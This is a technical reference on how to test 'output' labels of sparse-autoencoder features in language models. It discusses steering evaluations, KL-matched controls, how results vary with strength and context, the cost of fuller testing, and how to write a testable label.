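The chosen amount in step 2 is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is a token's probability without the edit and q its probability with it, the divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens. If there are two equally likely tokens, an edit that moves one from 50% to about 81% has a KL of 0.25, and an edit that moves it to about 90% has a KL of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues hold the KL fixed because a strong enough edit makes the model write the same thing after every prompt, which makes any feature easy to describe.

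The evaluation uses an SAE with random weights as one control and assigns each label to the wrong feature as another. Real features with their own labels scored higher than both controls, especially with stronger steering. Scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones. Another version of the evaluation ablates the feature instead of amplifying it.

If a feature does almost nothing at its natural values, fixing the KL means steering it with larger and larger multiples until the output changes by the required amount. Every feature therefore has a sizeable effect by construction, so a good score for a label does not show that the feature has any noticeable effect without steering.

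### Picking the steered text out of three

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) turn the test into a multiple-choice question in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They give the model three short openings, such as "I think" and "We", and clamp the feature at every token position while the model writes up to 25 tokens. They use four clamp values per feature, two positive and two negative, chosen to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5, which produces 12 texts. They do the same with two random features at matching KL values. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

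They used this test and an input test to compare three ways of writing labels. MaxAct shows an explainer model the texts that activate the feature most. VocabProj applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the decoder direction, then shows the explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange clamps the feature on 32 random passages and shows it the tokens whose logits change most.

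For residual-stream SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right set for 49.2% of MaxAct labels, 56.5% of VocabProj labels and 54.9% of TokenChange labels. Combining all three sources raised the rate to about 66%. If the judge recognised the right set for some features and guessed for the rest, it recognised about 24% of the features from MaxAct labels, 35% from VocabProj labels and half from all three combined.

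The advantage of the output-based labels is less general than it looks in the main results. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, the three methods scored about the same (44.1%, 42.8% and 43.4%, each with a margin of 2.3 points). Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the test as fairly noisy.

The test covers a narrow range of strengths. For small edits, KL grows with the square of the strength, so raising KL from 0.25 to 0.5 takes only about 40% more strength. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried KL values of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features and got similar results, but the text became more repetitive.

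The judge also sees texts from the positive and negative clamps together. For a feature labelled as being about epidemics and other urgent global issues, the positive clamp produced text about epidemics and crises, and the negative clamp produced text about films, jobs and software. The label passes if either half matches it, so a feature that suppresses a topic when active could pass with a label that says it promotes the topic. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two cases. Half of the texts also come from negative clamps, which are outside the feature's natural range.

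### A score without a judge

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, wanted a quick way to find features that steer well. Their output score uses a list of tokens in place of a written label, namely the 20 tokens that score highest in the calculation that VocabProj uses. They run the model on a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and add ten times the largest activation of any feature in the prompt to the feature's value. Then they find the listed token that now ranks highest among all tokens and compute

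P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P in the steered run minus P in the unsteered run, where P is a token's probability multiplied by a factor based on its rank. This factor is almost exactly 1 for any token near the top of a vocabulary of 256,000, so the score is essentially the probability that the steered model gives to one of the listed tokens. One feature, whose listed tokens are all forms of "hair", scored 0.808, so the steered model gave a single one of these tokens a probability of about 81% as the next word after "In my experience,".

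A steering factor of 10 is a very strong edit. With one feature, steering too hard produced the word "hair" over and over, while a well-chosen strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The 20 tokens come from the same calculation that gives the model's output at extreme strengths, so the score partly measures how close a factor of 10 comes to that limit.

The edit formula also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, which probably accounts for a small part of the score at this strength.

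A feature can clearly affect the model's output and still have an output score near zero. For example, one feature fires on the word "primary", and its top tokens are forms of that word. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". The output score was 0.000005 because "school" was not among the tokens used to calculate it.

The score has no control, but Arad and colleagues compared selecting features by score with selecting them at random. They sampled 100 features per layer in two Gemma 2 models and counted how many listed tokens appeared in steered text. Features with an output score of at least 0.9 averaged 1.1 to 1.4 listed tokens per text, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for all features. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain.

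AxBench is a fairer test because a judge rates the steered text instead of counting listed tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Filtering therefore multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as twofold to threefold because they compare their filtered features with the lower scores Wu and colleagues originally reported, not with their own unfiltered features.

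*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports an independent check in which selecting features by output score raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.233 in Gemma-2-2B, and by similar proportions in two other models. The output score is therefore useful for choosing which features to steer, but a high score is weak evidence of what a feature does at lower strengths or after other prompts.

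### Why a good input score is not enough

The evidence suggests that a feature with an accurate input label doesn't necessarily have predictable effects, so researchers can't skip the output tests. In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and intervention scores. Arad and colleagues found that few features have both a high output score and a high input score. They define the input score as the share of a feature's top activating tokens that are also on its list of 20.

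*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* trained 90 SAEs and compared how well a judge could predict their features' activations from labels with how well the features steered. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30. In a pair of SAEs, the one with better input labels also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among features selected for strong steering, the correlation was 0.08 and no longer significant. Both scores are averages over each SAE, so these results don't show how the scores relate for single features.

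*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effects of steering features in four models with the coefficients researchers use to select those features. The typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and it had the opposite sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs of task and feature. Some of the gap in size probably arises because this comparison used the features with the largest coefficients. Researchers also select features this way when they look for the feature behind a behaviour.

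A feature's input and output labels can differ without either being wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and makes words about war more likely. Together, the two labels describe phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had both passed their tests. The labels were similar for 41 features, complementary for 23, and unrelated for 13. For the other 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label.

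### The argument, premise by premise

1. A researcher can check an input label on ordinary text, without editing the model.
2. An output label is a claim about what changes when someone edits the feature.
3. Whether this claim is true can vary with the strength, the context, the type of edit and the readout.
4. A test usually fixes these at one setting or a few, often close to the setting that produced the label.
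5. So a good score supports the label only near the tested setting.

The first two premises follow from what the labels mean. The third is empirical, and the curves, sign changes and failed ablations in earlier sections support it for many features but not all. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested it directly on labels in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They treat validation as a grid, with steering strength along one side and what the researcher steers (one feature, several features together, or a matched random direction) along the other, and the usual check covers one cell of it.

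In other cells, they found effects that changed the label. Some features in a Qwen and a Gemma model had been labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the text that activates them most. Steering the Qwen features produced a contemplative voice, and steering the Gemma features produced a collective "we". They also found three features that could each be suppressed alone without harming unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the model's answers to placeholder text.

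The fourth premise fits the three tests above to different degrees:

| Source | Where the label comes from | Where the test takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | additive steering on 10 passages that activate the feature | additive steering on 30 more passages from the same pool |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, TokenChange | clamping on 32 random passages | clamping on 3 short openings, with longer text |
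| Arad and colleagues | decoder direction and unembedding matrix | the same tokens, at a factor of 10, after 1 prompt |

TokenChange comes closest to testing a label under new conditions, because both its prompts and its readout differ from those that produced the label. In the other two cases, a good score mostly shows that the label accurately describes the original measurement.

The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion depends on how well a result generalizes to other settings. For contexts, we can estimate this roughly. If a label holds in all n contexts drawn at random from some population, then with 95% confidence it fails in at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of that population. This bound is 63% for three contexts, so a label that holds in all three could still be wrong more often than right. The bound falls to 9.5% for 30 contexts and 3% for 100. Even 100 contexts give no information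 about kinds of text outside that population.

The same calculation doesn't work for steering strength, because nobody has a natural population of strengths to sample from. A feature can promote a token at two strengths and suppress it at a third. A researcher could still justify extrapolating to untested strengths, for example by showing that the feature's decoder direction points at one cluster of tokens and that few layers remain after the edit. Without such a reason, the label is supported only at the strengths tested.

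### What a full test would cost

One pass of the model over a passage gives the activations of all 65,536 features in a dictionary. Paulo and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens in passages of 256 tokens, which takes about 39,000 passes. These passes provide the data for testing every input label in the layer.

An edited pass tests only one feature, because editing two at once mixes their effects. Suppose a researcher wants to test each output label at six strengths, with both additive steering and clamping, in 100 contexts. This takes

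6 × 2 × 100 = 1,200 passes per feature

and 1,200 × 65,536, or about 79 million passes, for the dictionary. It is roughly 2,000 times as many as for the input labels, and running a control feature alongside each one doubles it.

The cost of judging grows much less. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with a 70-billion-parameter judge costs $588 per 100,000 features, at 100 passages each. At the same price per text, judging 65,536 features would cost about $385 with 100 passages each and about $4,600 with 1,200 texts each.

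Researchers can reduce the computation by reusing the results of the layers before the edit, or by testing a random sample of features if they only want to know how good the labels are overall. With 300 features, the grid above needs 360,000 passes. A gradient estimates the effect of a small edit to every feature on one logit with a single backward pass, but it can be badly wrong for larger edits.

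Arad and colleagues report that computing the output score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, so scoring 65,536 features at even a single setting would take about 109 hours.

Writing an output label takes little computation for one feature, but this advantage also disappears at scale. TokenChange processes 1,024 tokens (32 passages of 32 tokens) in each feature's edited run. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count 3.2 million tokens for MaxAct, but these serve all features at once, so TokenChange has processed more after about 3,100 features. They nevertheless estimate that TokenChange needs about 400 times less computation than MaxAct to label every MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B. That estimate corresponds to only about 8,000 tokens for TokenChange, so it seems to leave out the separate edited run that each neuron needs.

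### Choosing a matched control

An input label can be tested against text that doesn't activate the feature, and any corpus contains plenty of it. The control for an output label is another edit, so the researcher has to decide what the two edits should have in common. The edits could add vectors of equal length, change the output distribution by the same KL divergence, or start from features with the same activation. Each choice rules out a different explanation for why a label passed the test. Matching on KL divergence rules out that the label passed just because its feature disturbed the output more, but it doesn't show that a typical edit of the feature is strong enough to matter.

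The topic of the control also matters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare each feature with two random ones, which are usually unrelated to it. If a feature makes the model write about birdwatching and the random features make it write about tax and software, the label "animals" would pass as easily as "birdwatching". A neighbouring feature, such as one for fishing or hunting, would be a harder control and separate the two labels. Input tests have a similar weakness when their non-activating passages are random, and Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of these passages needs more work.

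A test can also fail because of a mistake in the edit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests SAE features on a toy model whose true features are known. Its first steering test always pushed features in the positive direction. One feature pointed the opposite way to the true one, so the push drove the output below zero, where the final ReLU cuts it off, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The researchers could recognise the error because they knew the true features. In a language model, where the true features are unknown, the same result would look like a feature with no effect.

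### Four objections

**Input labels also depend on the corpus and the activation threshold.** A feature that never fires on one corpus may fire on another. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one Gemma 2 9B dictionary never fired on their 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1% never fired on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output labels of features that Neuronpedia lists as "dead", meaning that they never fire, and activated 62% of those from the residual stream. The threshold matters because labels written from a feature's strongest examples fit its weaker activations less well.

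An input label depends on the corpus and the activation threshold, so it should state both. But a researcher can change the threshold without rerunning the model, and running the model on a new corpus gives data on every feature at once. Testing a new steering strength requires a separate run for every feature in every context. Both kinds of label depend on test conditions, but output labels take far more runs to check across those conditions.

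**A label read from the weights does not depend on steering strength.** VocabProj takes one matrix multiplication and gives the same result for every prompt. It describes the part of a feature's effect that reaches the output directly, which may be most of the effect for features that point at one cluster of tokens. But using the label to describe the model's behaviour still means predicting what happens after an edit of some size. That prediction fails for the "primary" feature, where steering produces different tokens from the ones listed. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, the judge could match only about a third of VocabProj labels to the right text without guessing.

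Causal evidence may generalize better to new data, a point Paulo and colleagues make in favour of output labels, citing earlier work on causal inference. A feature might fire in contexts where words about reputation are likely without causing them, and that association could disappear in a different corpus. If changing the feature makes the words appear, that evidence doesn't depend on the association.

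This is a good reason to run interventions. But only the model's whole response to edits, including how it varies with context, stays fixed across corpora. A score from one test is an average of that response over some contexts at some strength. In the toy model from the start of this reference, the same small edit raised the score in one context and lowered it in the other. Both effects are causal, but their average depends on the mix of contexts. The objection therefore supports testing at more strengths and in more contexts.

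A user may need to validate a feature at only one strength. For example, a company that always steers its customer-service model with one feature at the same strength doesn't need to test other strengths. AxBench similarly scores each concept only at its best strength. The company still can't fix the context, because customers write the prompts, but the grid shrinks from 1,200 cells to 100.

People who find a feature labeled "hair" in a public database will use it with prompts, strengths and edits other than those used to test the label. If each feature was scored at its best strength, the score shows only that some strength works, and a reader who doesn't know which one can't reproduce the effect.

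### Writing an output label that someone can test

A testable label has to state the edit, the range of values, the contexts, the readout and the matched control. The "hair" feature from Arad and colleagues shows what this involves. Their measurement supports a narrow statement, that adding ten times the largest activation in the prompt makes a form of "hair" the likely next word after "In my experience,". A researcher who believes that the feature promotes hair-related words in ordinary use could propose the following label instead, with thresholds chosen before the test:

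| Part | In the label "hair" | In a testable label |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | not stated | clamping where the feature is inactive, ablation where it is active |
| Range of values | not stated | the 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of its active values |
| Contexts | not stated | 100 held-out web passages where it is inactive and 100 where it is active |
| Readout | not stated | average logit of "hair", "Hair" and "hairs" minus the average of all logits, at the edited token |
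| Matched control | none | another feature from the same layer, with an edit of the same length in each passage |

Written out, the label is: "Clamping this feature to any of four values from its natural range raises the logits of 'hair', 'Hair' and 'hairs', relative to the average logit, in at least 90 of 100 web passages where it is inactive. Ablating it lowers them in at least 90 of 100 passages where it is active. A control edit of the same length produces either effect in at most 60 of 100 passages."

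Clamping only where the feature is inactive avoids the sign problem described earlier. The test takes 500 edited runs for the feature and 500 for its control.

A failed test can also show how to revise the label. If the logits rise at the 25th and 50th percentiles but fall at the 95th, the researcher can keep the label and narrow the range of steering strengths it covers. If clamping the feature has the predicted effect but ablating it has none, other features may produce the same effect, and the label should mention only amplification. A token's logit can rise without the word ever appearing, so someone who wants the model to write about hair would need to test again by judging the generated text instead of the logits.
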